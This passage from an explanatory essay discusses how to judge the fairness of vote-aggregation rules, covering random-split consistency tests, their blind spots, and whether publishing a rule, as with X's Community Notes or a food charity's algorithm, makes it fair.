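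But consistency alone can't show that a rule is fair. A rule that always puts A first is consistent, which is why Berker and colleagues consider only rules that treat all voters alike and all options alike. Even among such rules, choosing the most consistent one can favour the majority. Suppose again that 60 users approve ten comments and 40 approve ten others, and the site highlights ten. If it picks the most approved comments, it will highlight none of those the 40 approve, and both random halves of the users will produce that same list about 94 per cent of the time. If it shares the places in proportion to each group's size, the halves will produce identical lists only about 70 per cent of the time, because a small change in a half's make-up can move a place from one group to the other.

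The random split also can't reveal problems that affect both halves equally. If the site never collected the shopkeeper's vote, or treated angry replies as approval, both halves will contain the same mistake and may agree perfectly. Consistency between the halves is a good test of whether a result depends on which of the available voters happened to take part, but it can't measure how the result would change if it included voters who were never available.

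The method has other weaknesses. It treats votes as fixed, although people may vote differently if they know their ballots will help choose the rule. Extra support for an option can also hurt it by making the method switch to a different rule. Berker and colleagues prove that no method with certain other desirable properties can avoid this problem, but it rarely occurred in their experiments.

### Is it enough to publish the rule?

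Berker and colleagues also argue that a formal method can stop a powerful person, such as an incumbent seeking re-election, from changing the rules to win. The city would have to commit to the method and the list of acceptable rules before anyone saw the votes. A more general version of their argument is that, since every rule has faults, a published rule with known faults is better than a secret one.

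Community Notes supports this view. X publishes the system's code and ratings, so outside researchers could find the second line of disagreement that its model misses. Nobody outside Meta can check Meta's version as closely.

Disclosure is especially useful when a system learns its rule from data. An and Du say that many such systems combine people's preferences without anyone explicitly examining the values involved. Kevin Baum and Marija Slavkovik, in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, likewise find that methods for aligning AI with human values often combine different people's views only implicitly. If developers use a training penalty to encourage a property such as equal treatment, the system can still violate it without anyone noticing. An and Du suggest stating audit criteria as axioms, which would give outsiders specific properties to test.

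Publishing a rule helps people who want to manipulate the result. It can also reduce trust, sometimes for good reason. One volunteer at the food charity trusted the organisation less after learning that its staff gave little weight to poverty, income and access to food, the factors she cared about most. She still considered the algorithm fair because everyone had helped build it.

The argument for disclosure is a convincing reason to publish a rule rather than keep it secret, unless manipulation is a serious danger, but it is a much weaker defence of the rule itself. X users can now read how much a reply counts compared with a like, but they can't change it. Publishing the food charity's voting weights would not have given the people who eat the food a vote.
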